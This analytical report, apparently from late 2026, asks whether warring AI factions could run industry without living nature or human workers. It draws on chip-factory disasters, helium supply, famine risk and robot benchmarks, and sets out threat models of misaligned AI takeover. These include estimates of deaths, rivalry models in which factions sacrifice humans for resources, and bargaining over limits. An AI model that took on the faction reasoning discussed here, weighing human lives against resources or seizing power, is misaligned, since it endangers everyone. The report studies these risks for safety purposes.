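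A weaker earthquake can cost more than a stronger one if it is closer to the factories. The magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion (US$160 million), compared with NT$3 billion for the 2024 earthquake, although it caused no structural damage to the buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* puts the number of affected wafers at 10,000 to 20,000, at most about half a day's output. An earthquake in February 2016 disrupted production more, and TSMC (2016) expected it to delay about 100,000 wafers into the next quarter.

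### Chip factories and data centres in the same storm

The Texas freeze of February 2021 hit both chip factories and data centres, and the data centres did much better. Every operator that DCD (2021) interviewed had at least 48 hours of diesel on site, and one of them, Digital Realty, got through power cuts of 6 to 14 hours. A few data centres failed, including a health care company's, which was down for 11 hours.

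NXP had to shut both its Austin factories on 15 February. It had generators too, but used them to keep its chemicals and safety systems stable, not to make chips. NXP normally takes a week to idle a factory safely and two more to restart it, but this time the staff had only hours to shut down. Pipes froze and burst, and workers later had to cut through the roof so a crane could lower in new parts for the air system. In mid-March the company was still checking that the sites were safe.

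After a shutdown, Samsung's Austin factory took more than a month to return to full capacity. The shutdown affected 71,000 wafers and cost the company $270 million to $360 million, DCD reported.

The comparison is a little unfair to the factories, because their power stayed off for longer. NXP's utilities didn't return until late February, and by then most data centres would have run out of diesel unless trucks kept delivering more. But a data centre that shuts down cleanly loses no chips and, if its pipes are intact, can restart once the power is back, while a factory has thousands of half-finished wafers to inspect and about a thousand machines to test.

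### A fire and a drought

In March 2021 a plating machine caught fire at a factory in Japan. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) reports that the fire burned 11 machines, about 2% of the building's total, and 5% of the clean room on one floor. The other floor was untouched, but it couldn't finish chips on its own, so the whole building stopped. Production resumed 29 days after the fire and returned to its old level 97 days after the fire, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021).

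The recovery took 97 days even with equipment makers and partner companies rushing to supply replacements. If a war damaged fifty factories at once, along with the firms that make their machines, recovery would take far longer.

Taiwan also had a drought that year, its worst in 56 years, and some reservoirs fell below 5% of capacity. The government cut the water supply to two science parks in Taichung by 15%, but TSMC said that its operations there were unaffected, according to South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers' water supplies cut as drought threatens island's reserves*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC and UMC Are Trucking in Water to Prevent Further Chip Shortages* reports that chipmakers brought in water by truck and already recycled over 85% of their waste water. Even so, one science park in the south uses 175,000 tonnes of water a day, about as much as the cooling towers of fifty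 100-megawatt data centres.

Rice growers did much worse. The government cut off irrigation to about a fifth of the farmland that normally gets it, according to The Japan Times (2021), and one grower complained that the drought hadn't affected the chipmakers. Chip factories cope without water no better than rice does, but they kept running because officials gave them priority. An AI faction that controlled the reservoirs could give them the same priority, regardless of whether people had enough to eat.

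### Quartz, neon and helium

Chip factories also depend on some materials that come from very few places. To grow silicon crystals, manufacturers melt silicon at over 1,400 °C in crucibles made of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the town and stopped work at both mining companies there. The larger one resumed work about two weeks later, before the crucible makers ran short of quartz.

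Neon fills the lasers that print all but the finest layers of a chip. Ukraine purified roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon until the Russian invasion of 2022 stopped its two main producers. Prices rose sharply, but chipmakers got by on stockpiles, recycling and new suppliers, many of them Chinese.

The 2026 war on Iran was a harder test because it disrupted the supply of helium, which factories blow across the back of a wafer during etching to carry heat away evenly. Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) describes how Qatar halted production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Later strikes did damage that cut annual helium exports by 14% and will take years to repair, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments. Helium is also hard to store because its transport containers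 keep it cold for only 35 to 48 days before it begins to escape.

The countries that make most of the advanced chips were badly exposed. South Korea got about 65% of its helium from Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar. On 9 June, *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026) warned that East Asian factories had almost used up their emergency stocks and would have to ration.

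Yet two weeks later, the big chipmakers were still producing at full pace, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. In November, about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes a chemist who had heard of no factory closing, although one small American chipmaker said a supplier was rationing helium.

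Chipmakers use only about a quarter of the world's helium, so the 70% of supply that remained was nearly three times what they needed, and they could outbid almost everyone else for it. Underground caverns also hold more than a year's supply for the chip industry. By July the United States had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

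If every source of helium were lost at once, the factories would have to stop or change how they etch wafers once the storage caverns were empty. Neon could replace helium for cooling, but a physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much.

### How concentrated the industry still is

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. The machines that print their finest layers all come from ASML in the Netherlands, which ships a few dozen a year. Each one fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce extreme-ultraviolet light. Air would absorb that light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes.

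New factories have begun to spread production out. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, and Intel began making its own most advanced chips there in 2025. TSMC expects Arizona to eventually have about 30% of its most advanced capacity. TSMC's factory in Japan, open since 2024, makes older types of chip, as will the one it is building in Germany. The Japanese company Rapidus aims to mass-produce leading-edge chips from 2027.

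An earthquake in Taiwan would therefore stop a somewhat smaller share of the world's production than it would have in 2023. But the new factories use the same ASML machines, Zeiss mirrors and Spruce Pine quartz, so they would help little if a disaster cut off those suppliers.

### Living on the chips that are left

A faction that ruined the conditions for making chips would have to rely on the chips that already existed. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, 64% of them would still work after five years. If the faction's computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, it would have grown 32-fold in that time, so the faction would end up with 0.64 ÷ 32, or 2%, of what it might have had.

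That is a serious disadvantage in a race, but it wouldn't quickly destroy the faction. In the worst nuclear winter, most people would die within two years, while most of the accelerators would still work if they had power and cooling.

A stockpile could delay the decline. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators that lost 9% a year would need 9,000 replacements annually, so a faction that started with 90,000 spares could keep it at full size for ten years but couldn't expand it. This assumes that the spares didn't deteriorate and that the faction also stored pumps and power supplies.

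Going back to older chips would have limited benefits. Larger circuits tolerate larger specks of dust, but the Taiwanese factories in 1999 and NXP's in 2021 used much older processes and still lost weeks of production. Older chips also need more power for the same work. A Pentium III, an Intel processor from 1999, could do about 2 billion calculations a second on 28 watts. Matching one H100 would take half a million of them, which would use 14 megawatts, 20,000 times as much power as the H100. An AI chip designed for the old process would do much better than a Pentium but would still need far more power than an H100.

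Sealed factories are a more promising idea, and today's factories are already partly sealed. Robots carry wafers between machines in closed boxes, partly because people shed skin and hair, and clean rooms recirculate most of their air. A Japanese system called Minimal Fab needs no clean room because its small machines pass tiny wafers along in sealed capsules. Its circuits, however, are far too coarse for an AI accelerator. Dirty outside air caused none of the stoppages in Taiwan, Texas or Japan. A sealed factory would still need power, water, gases and spare parts from outside, and losing power was enough to stop UMC and Samsung.

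AI systems might also invent a sturdier way to make chips, though extreme-ultraviolet printing took about 30 years to go from the first experiments to mass production, and much of that time went into building and fixing hardware. AI could shorten the work considerably, but a faction would still need the new method running before it wrecked the old factories, because developing it would take chips and precision parts that only the existing industry makes.

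## What do people and machine industry each need from living nature?

People get nearly all their food from living nature, and most would be starving within a year if farming stopped. Machine industry takes only a few materials from plants, such as charcoal and rubber, and could replace them fairly cheaply. But in late 2026 it still depends on tens of millions of workers, who need food.

### What would kill people, and how soon

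Farmland supplies well over 90% of people's calories. Since the world usually stores less than four months' worth of grain, losing a single year's harvest everywhere would kill a large share of humanity. Most other losses of living nature would kill fewer people or take longer to do so.

| Loss | When deaths would begin | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water | Days to weeks | Thirst, then diseases such as cholera |
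| All crops | Within a season | Grain stores run out |
| Fish | Months to years | Only a little over 1% of the world's calories, but much of the protein in some poor coastal countries |
| Pollinating animals | Years | Fewer fruits, vegetables and nuts |
| Stable climate | Within a year if sunlight dims suddenly, decades if warming is gradual | Failed harvests, heat |
| Farm soil | Decades to centuries | Harvests shrink slowly |

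Wheat, rice and maize don't need pollinating animals, so losing all pollinators would reduce total crop production by only perhaps 5 to 8%. People would mainly lose vitamins, and Harvard researchers estimated in 2015 that this would cause about 1.4 million extra deaths a year.

Soil disappears slowly. A ploughed field typically loses about a millimetre a year, so 30 centimetres would last about 300 years.

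Farming also depends on industry. Roughly half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, which factories make from air and, usually, natural gas. A war that destroyed those factories would cut harvests within a season or two, even if it harmed no plant or animal directly.

### Could ecological collapse end humanity?

EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues against some conservationists' warning that the loss of species could bring down civilization, although the group itself works to protect biodiversity. The paper assumes that each basic service of nature, such as supplying nitrogen to the soil, needs between 1 and 20 species in each type of ecosystem. Across all services and 85 to 500 types of ecosystem, that comes to about 7,500 to 81,500 species, less than 1% of those alive today. At current extinction rates, losing the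 other 99% would take about 7,000 years.

The group also looked for cases in which one ecosystem's collapse spread to others, and found only six candidates. In one, a die-off of starfish turned kelp forests into sea-urchin barrens. None of the six caused neighbouring ecosystems to collapse. Land devastated by volcanoes or by the herbicide Agent Orange tended to recover within 40 to 80 years.

The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich made the best-known case for the other side in 1981, comparing species to the rivets in an aircraft's wing. The plane can lose many rivets and still fly, but nobody knows which loss will make the wing fail. In 2018 the ecologists Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza took the narrower position that most kinds of environmental damage would not threaten humanity's existence, but that climate change, disruption of fresh water and ocean acidification might. These can reinforce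 themselves and one another, and their worst effects arrive long after the cause.

The species count is a weak argument, because nobody has shown that so few species could support farming on a whole planet. EcoResilience Initiative itself calls the estimate very low. The recoveries are better evidence, but they happened in places surrounded by healthy nature, which supplied seeds and animals. The Netherlands, the group's example of a rich country with little wildlife left, imports a lot of food and animal feed.

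Still, the group is probably right that today's pressures will not drive people extinct. It proposes fertilizer and irrigation for worn-out soil, and recycling and desalination for scarce water. These would work as long as people had functioning industry. If AI factions had taken over or wrecked that industry, a loss that people could otherwise manage might become a famine.

An ecological collapse could also kill billions of people without causing human extinction, if enough species remained to support the survivors. EcoResilience Initiative considers today's rates of species extinction, not an industry that dims the sunlight or heats the planet by 10 °C. It acknowledges that cascades seem to happen more often when the climate changes the underlying physical conditions. In that case, heat or failed harvests would probably kill people before the loss of species did.

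### What industry takes from plants and rivers

Silicon starts as quartz, which furnaces heat to about 2,000 °C with carbon:

SiO₂ + 2 C → Si + 2 CO

Making a tonne of silicon takes at least 0.86 tonnes of carbon. Some smelters get part of it from charcoal, which contains few impurities, and add wood chips to keep the mixture loose so that gas can escape. Coal and coke can also supply the carbon.

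| Input | Substitute | Approximate cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal and wood chips for silicon | Low-ash coal and coke | More impurities to remove |
| Natural rubber for tyres | Synthetic rubber made from oil or gas | Somewhat higher price; heavy tyres may wear out sooner |
| Pine resin in solder flux | Synthetic resins | Very little |
| River water for cooling | Seawater, or dry coolers | Dry cooling for a steam power station costs three to four times as much to build and reduces yearly output by about 2% |

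The price of raw silicon from the furnace hardly affects the price of chips. A 30-centimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, and that much raw silicon costs less than 50 cents. A finished wafer of advanced chips sells for more than $15,000. If raw silicon cost ten times as much, a wafer would cost perhaps ten dollars more, allowing for waste.

Natural rubber is harder to replace, especially in aircraft tyres, which are made almost entirely from it because they have to withstand sudden heat and shock. But an industry can switch to synthetic rubber quickly. After Japan cut off the United States' main supply of natural rubber in the Second World War, American factories raised their output of synthetic rubber from under 10,000 tonnes in 1941 to about 800,000 in 1945. Vehicles can also run on rails or steel tracks, and a robot bolted to a factory floor needs no tyres.

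A cooling system needs water but not the organisms in it, and it can run more reliably without them. In August 2025, a swarm of jellyfish clogged the seawater intakes of the Gravelines nuclear plant in France and stopped four reactors.

Coal, oil and gas formed from ancient organisms, but extracting them requires no living ones. So an industry could give up everything it takes directly from living nature without much difficulty.

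### Feeding the workers

People are the living things that industry can't yet do without. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Ajeya Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. If nobody could work on farms, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. The same is true of mines, ports, power grids and factories.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has made a proper count, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain. A faction that destroyed farming altogether would lose these people within months, and its supply of parts and power soon after.

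But that dependence protects only a small share of people. Suppose industry needs 30 million workers, each with two family members to feed. These 90 million people would need about 23 million tonnes of dry food a year, less than 1% of the world's grain harvest. Even the worst nuclear winter in the Rutgers simulations would leave about 10% of crop production. A faction that controlled the remaining food could keep its workers alive while billions of others starved.

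During the German siege of Leningrad, hundreds of thousands of people starved while some factories continued to make weapons. In late November 1941, the city gave manual workers 250 grams of bread a day and most other people 125. Many workers died as well, and production fell sharply, so this rationing did not work well even for the factories.

Automation would shrink the protected group further. The last column of the next table shows the electricity needed to feed these people on protein from hydrogen-eating bacteria, at 830 watts per person, if the faction had no farms.

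| Share of today's work that still needs people | Workers | People to feed, with families | Electricity to feed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 30 million | 90 million | 75 GW |
| 5% | 1.5 million | 4.5 million | 3.7 GW |
| 1% | 300,000 | 900,000 | 0.75 GW |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 90,000 | 0.075 GW |

The world's data centres now use about 55 gigawatts on average. Feeding everyone in the first row would take more power than that, but feeding everyone in the last row would take less than one large AI data centre uses.

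These figures are probably too low, because workers also need doctors, housing and clean water, and most of them depend on an economy that serves everyone else too. A country where most people are starving may not keep its ports open. Even so, a faction could stop needing most people many years before it stopped needing people altogether.

### What robots could do in November 2026

On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of this kind. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The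 robot succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

A 96% success rate means one failure in 25 attempts. If each attempt took a minute and a person needed two minutes to fix each failure, one person could look after about 12 robots. That would cut the number of people needed for the job by over 90%.

Success also varies a lot between tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Its predecessor never completed either task.

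General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, the model practised five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded in 43.

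GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor in every attempt. But across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Soft objects, including the many cables and hoses in a data centre, are difficult for robots to handle.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports that the top language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, or $230 an hour.

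Playground calculates that the best model could finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year if progress continued at its pace since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend is based on little evidence. The leading model's odds of beating an older reference model rose about ninefold in three months, but two releases eight days apart account for a factor of five. Another such jump may come soon, or it may take a year.

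### Brains, bodies and repairs

Cotra thinks that humanoid robots are limited mainly by their AI, and Binder (2026) agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He argues that a crude hand can do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. His examples are the remote-controlled arms that people have used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and the simple two-part metal hook that amputees have used to farm and weld.

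The robots at Fukushima are evidence against this. Skilled people controlled them, but the Scorpion's crawler belt got stuck and its operators had to leave the robot behind. Better judgement might have avoided a few of the robots' failures, but they would still have needed sturdy bodies.

Lee is more worried about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. He also expects companies to keep pairing specialized machines with people, because a fixed robot and a person to load it often cost less than a humanoid.

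Frequent breakdowns might be less of an obstacle than Lee suggests. If a robot works nonstop for a week and then needs 20 hours of another robot's labour, repairs take about 12% of all robot labour. A company might find that too expensive, but an industry without people could keep running. It would fail if it needed a repair that no robot could do, or if spare parts ran out.

### How fast could robots replace the workers?

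Binder estimates how quickly an industry could grow once AI could do all human work. He starts with US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. They show how much steel, electricity and machinery it would take to build a second copy of the whole industry. If robots did all the labour and nearly all output went into expansion, the copy would take about a year to build, or somewhat longer with construction delays.

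Today's economy can't grow like this because new factories would have no workers, so people consume about four fifths of its output. Robots would remove that limit. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates six months for a robot costing about $100,000.

Both calculations assume a robot that works as well as a person, which nobody can buy yet. Binder also expects a slow start, because machine tools are scarce and power stations take years to build. He thinks that if suitable AI existed today, electricity generation would double in about four years and robot production would reach tens of millions of units within a few years.

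*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explores what happens if some essential physical tasks resist automation. If computing power has an upper limit, people keep their jobs wherever automation would use too much of it. If computing power can grow without limit, people remain necessary only if machines cannot do at least one essential physical task at all. The paper assumes that such tasks exist but does not identify one, so it gives no evidence of a permanent obstacle to automation.

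Binder replies that an economy that needed people for one task in 20 could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to it. That is a good argument about growth, but a faction that had let its workers starve would have nobody to do that task.

In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI might exist within five years. Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years below 10%. The robot results of late 2026 support Cotra's view a little, because control is improving fast, but they provide almost no evidence about durability and cost, Lee's main concerns. If Playground's faster trend held and a few years of building followed, robots might replace most workers in the early 2030s. Lee expects going from a good prototype to 100 million affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years, which would delay that replacement to the 2040s or later.

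A faction that destroyed farming in 2027 would therefore almost certainly ruin its own industry as well. By the late 2030s it might not.

### What an independent industry would need

To need no living thing, an industry would have to meet all of these conditions at once:

| Condition | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Replace charcoal, rubber and other materials from plants | Possible, though some substitutes would need new factories |
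| Mine and transport raw materials | Partly met: driverless trucks and trains carry ore in Western Australia, but people maintain them |
| Keep power stations and grids working | Not met |
| Run and repair chip factories | Not met: robots carry the wafers, but people fix the machines |
| Build new robots | Partly met: the Japanese company Fanuc has had robots making robots for weeks without staff, using parts from outside |
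| Repair every machine in the chain, including the robots | Not met |
| Deal with unfamiliar problems without human experts | Partly met in software and research, much less in physical work |

Cotra adds that such an industry would have to adapt to changes in its surroundings, including any heat and pollution it caused. She also distinguishes what AI could do from what its owners have set it up to do. If people were still repairing the power stations when disaster struck, an AI that knew how to repair them might not get enough robots built before the electricity failed.

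She uses "adequacy" for the first stage at which machines could barely keep a sector going by themselves, and expects it to be hard to recognize. As long as people do a job better, nobody has much reason to hand it over entirely to machines as a test. A faction could therefore think it no longer needed people and discover its mistake only after those people had starved.

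## Would AI systems at war avoid harm that falls only on people?

AI systems at war probably would not reliably avoid harm that falls only on people. An AI that ruled alone could keep people alive while giving up almost nothing, so even a weak desire to do so might be enough. AI factions at war would sacrifice far more by showing the same restraint, because any faction that held back would lose ground to the others. They could avoid that loss by agreeing on limits, but the limits machines would most naturally choose would protect machines rather than people.

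Nobody has observed such a conflict. The evidence consists of arguments, simple models and personal guesses, so it is much weaker than evidence from a radiation test or a crop simulation.

### Indifference or rivalry

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he says he thinks an AI that was merely indifferent to people would still kill everyone. It would take whatever energy it could get, including the energy in plants and animals. If it enclosed the Sun to collect all the light, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a practical reason to get rid of people, since they had already built one superintelligence and might build a rival.

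Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of living nature yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. The world's plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would yield as much energy as humanity uses in nearly 30 years. An industry that used energy 300 times as fast as humanity does, enough for its waste heat to warm the planet by 10 °C, would use that up in five weeks, so an AI with no rivals would gain little by burning them.

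In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says people could die from an AI's indifference, but he considers three other causes more likely. An AI might be too weak to take over without killing many people, or it might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AI systems. A lead of a few days makes almost no difference to how much the AIs can collect in total, but it can decide which of them gets most of it. A faction might therefore seize resources from people, or expand so fast that it ruined their habitat, to avoid falling behind. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than to 99%.

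Soares answered that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. This is his main disagreement with Christiano about war. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies were competing closely for the lead in early 2026. That supports Christiano a little, although one company's AI could still gain a large lead once it began to improve itself.

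### What restraint would cost an AI without rivals

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimates in his 2025 Redwood Research notes on deaths after an AI takeover. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs (those that seriously violate their developers' intentions) seizing effectively all power. If that happened, he would expect about 50% of people to die, averaged over very different outcomes, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

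| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About a quarter of people on average |
| AIs that want people dead or changed beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |

These numbers could easily change. Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people at 50% in an earlier comment under Soares's post, and later cut it to about 20% after thinking it over.

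A little goodwill could change only the first row, since keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. An AI that planned to spread through the universe would lose the galaxies that drifted out of reach during the delay. By a common estimate, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe moves out of reach each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt's own figure is well under a billionth.

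People routinely spend more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. The AIs might care a little about people, or expect someone else, such as an alien civilization, to reward them for keeping people alive.

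One reader of the Redwood Research notes objected that an AI that slightly liked people might still prefer one more galaxy for something it liked better. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he means a kind of caring that sets aside a small share no matter how much there is to gain. He thinks few people would kill everyone on Earth to acquire a galaxy. Another reader considered this a quirk of human minds that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Nobody knows which kind of caring AI training would produce, so the 85% figure is shaky.

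Even if it is right, a slight motive would not be enough in some cases that Greenblatt lists. An AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or might never get around to such a minor priority. The case that matters most for a war is one in which several AIs compete and cannot coordinate.

### A model of the race

Suppose that human survival makes up a fraction *v* of everything a faction wants, and that sparing people costs it a fraction *c* of the resources it would otherwise end up with. If the rest of its goals grow in value in proportion to its resources, it spares people when

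*v* > *c*

| Situation | Value of human survival | Cost of sparing people | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | One millionth | One billionth | Spares them, because the benefit is 1,000 times the cost |
| Race with a rival | One millionth | 1% | Does not, because the cost is 10,000 times the benefit |

The faction has the same goals in both rows. Only the price has changed.

A cost of 1% doesn't require a long delay. Take two equal factions that both double in size every year and eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for *d* days, its share falls from a half to

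1 ÷ (1 + 2^(*d*/365))

After a pause of ten and a half days, the faction's share is 49.5%, which is 1% less than it would have had. A month's pause would leave it with about 3% less. If the factions doubled every month, a one-day pause would leave it with about 1% less. If the larger faction took everything, even a short pause could be ruinous.

People also need every faction to hold back, because everyone shares the same air and sunlight. If each of ten factions independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten did would be only 35%.

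Doubt about the others makes this worse. A faction that pauses while a rival ruins the environment anyway has paid the price and saved nobody. So it should hold back only if

*v* × *q* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that all the others hold back too. A faction that valued human survival at 2% and faced a cost of 1% would need to be more than 50% sure of its rivals. With nine rivals, it would need to be about 93% sure of each one.

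A faction could also choose an option that takes fewer resources than sparing the whole planet. Redwood Research suggests that an AI very slightly motivated to spare people might wreck the Earth's environment but keep people alive in a shelter. At 830 watts per person for food made from hydrogen and 900 for life support, a shelter for 100,000 people would need about 170 megawatts. Once total energy use had grown 17-fold, that would be less than a millionth of the supply of either of two equal factions. A faction that cared about the survival of the species could then spare the energy to run the shelter even in a race. A faction that spread the same slight concern evenly over 8.2 billion individuals would not find the shelter worthwhile. In this model, humanity could therefore survive while nearly everyone alive today dies.

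### Deaths that nobody intends

No faction in the model wants people dead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts futures in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all people by who intended to kill them. The intent can lie with states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI systems. The model fits the remaining category, in which nobody intends the deaths.

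Their example of unintended deaths involves competition but no war. Robots take over most work, win legal rights, and become the main producers and customers of the economy. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels earns more than farming it. Some regions also allow more pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines. People have too little money or political power to stop this, and most starve within a few years of the world giving up farming. The example has robots doing most of the work from 2030, which is very early, but the same thing could happen later.

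Critch and Tsimerman class some collateral deaths as intentional. They borrow a rule from the law on murder and count all the deaths as intentional if someone meant to kill a few people and nearly everyone died as a result. Suppose one faction attacked another's human supporters, and the resulting fires ruined the world's harvests. Their taxonomy would class the famine as intentional, although almost all the deaths were side effects. If the faction had attacked only its rival's machines and started the same fires, the famine would count as unintentional, and a promise never to target people would not have prevented it.

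### Could the factions agree on limits?

In the model, if both factions agreed to pause for the same month, neither would gain on the other, and the loss to each would fall back to a tiny fraction. A faction that valued human survival at a millionth would again be willing to accept that loss. But each faction would have to trust the other.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyses this kind of problem using an established theory of why wars happen. He explains that fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, so some peaceful division should suit both better. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40%.

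Such bargains fail when the sides disagree about who would win, or when one can't trust the other to keep its word. Rapid shifts in power make trust harder, because a side that is growing stronger can demand better terms later. The other side may prefer to fight before that happens. AI factions that could improve themselves would be prone to this problem, and if only one of them paused its self-improvement, power would shift to the other.

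Even after a war has started, both sides may gain from limiting it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game, in which the numbers show how well one side does:

| Its own choice | If the other side wages total war | If the other side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

Limiting the war is the best choice if the other side does the same, and the worst if it doesn't. With these numbers, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

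Enemies can reach that level of confidence without a treaty if they share what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are conspicuous dividing lines, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, that each side expects the other to respect. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose. For example, one country may spare another's cities partly because its own could be attacked in return.

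Goldstein writes that many of these lines would be missing in a war between AI and humanity. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory that people could offer to spare in return. Some of their data centres may be in human cities, so attacking them would kill people nearby.

Two AI factions would have much more in common with each other than with people. Both would own data centres and power stations, so a rule against destroying them would make sense to both. But neither would need farms or have children to feed. If Goldstein is right about symmetry, the factions could carefully limit a war without protecting people, except where people needed the same things as machines.

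Goldstein suggests publishing a list of penalties for acts of war, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. Each human city might be matched with a cluster of AI chips, which AIs would forfeit if they destroyed the city. That could give AI factions a reason to spare cities, but only if somebody was able and willing to enforce the penalty.

The AI Futures Project scenario is more hopeful. Three rival AIs come close to war but settle instead. One serves the United States and its allies, while the other two have alien goals and little interest in the Earth. The deal gives the first AI, which represents people, the Earth and 25% of the rest of the universe. The other two get the remaining 75%. To make the deal trustworthy, governments at first shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The three AIs then design a fourth, which runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces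 the agreement.

This scenario shows that a bargain is conceivable, but gives little evidence of how likely one is. Its main author, Steven, thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out. People also keep their planet in this story because one of the negotiators wants them to.

Without such a negotiator, peace might not help people much. A reader of Soares's post commented that several AIs could divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the talks. Another compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another and still subdued the people whose land they fought over.

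### Workers, allies and machinery worth protecting

Factions may have selfish reasons to keep people alive. One is their need for human workers, although that protects fewer people as robots improve.

People can also be useful allies. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might avoid killing people to keep their support during a transitional period. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the AI that serves the United States starts out behind its most dangerous rival but overtakes it because the American government gives it more computing power. Such support is most useful while people still control the power stations and data centres.

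An AI that shared people's goals might protect them through the war. The 2026 post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses Christiano's argument that such an AI could compete on equal terms with a hostile one by copying any strategy it used. If the fighting tore the Earth apart, the friendly AI could store people's minds on a computer until it was over. The post calls this idea "dodgy", and Greenblatt counts copying someone's mind without consent as death if the person would object on reflection. Having a protector is also risky, because the protector's enemies have a reason to threaten the people it cares about.

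A faction has a stronger reason for restraint in protecting its own machinery than in a slight concern for people. If it would lose 2% of its own industry by causing some kind of damage and 1% by holding back, it should hold back even if it cared nothing for people. Factions that relied on solar panels might therefore avoid darkening the sky, but this reasoning would not stop them from making the air unbreathable.

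A faction that expects to lose has less reason to protect machinery, because it may never use it. In 1991, Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells that their government could no longer hope to keep.

### Would people fight back?

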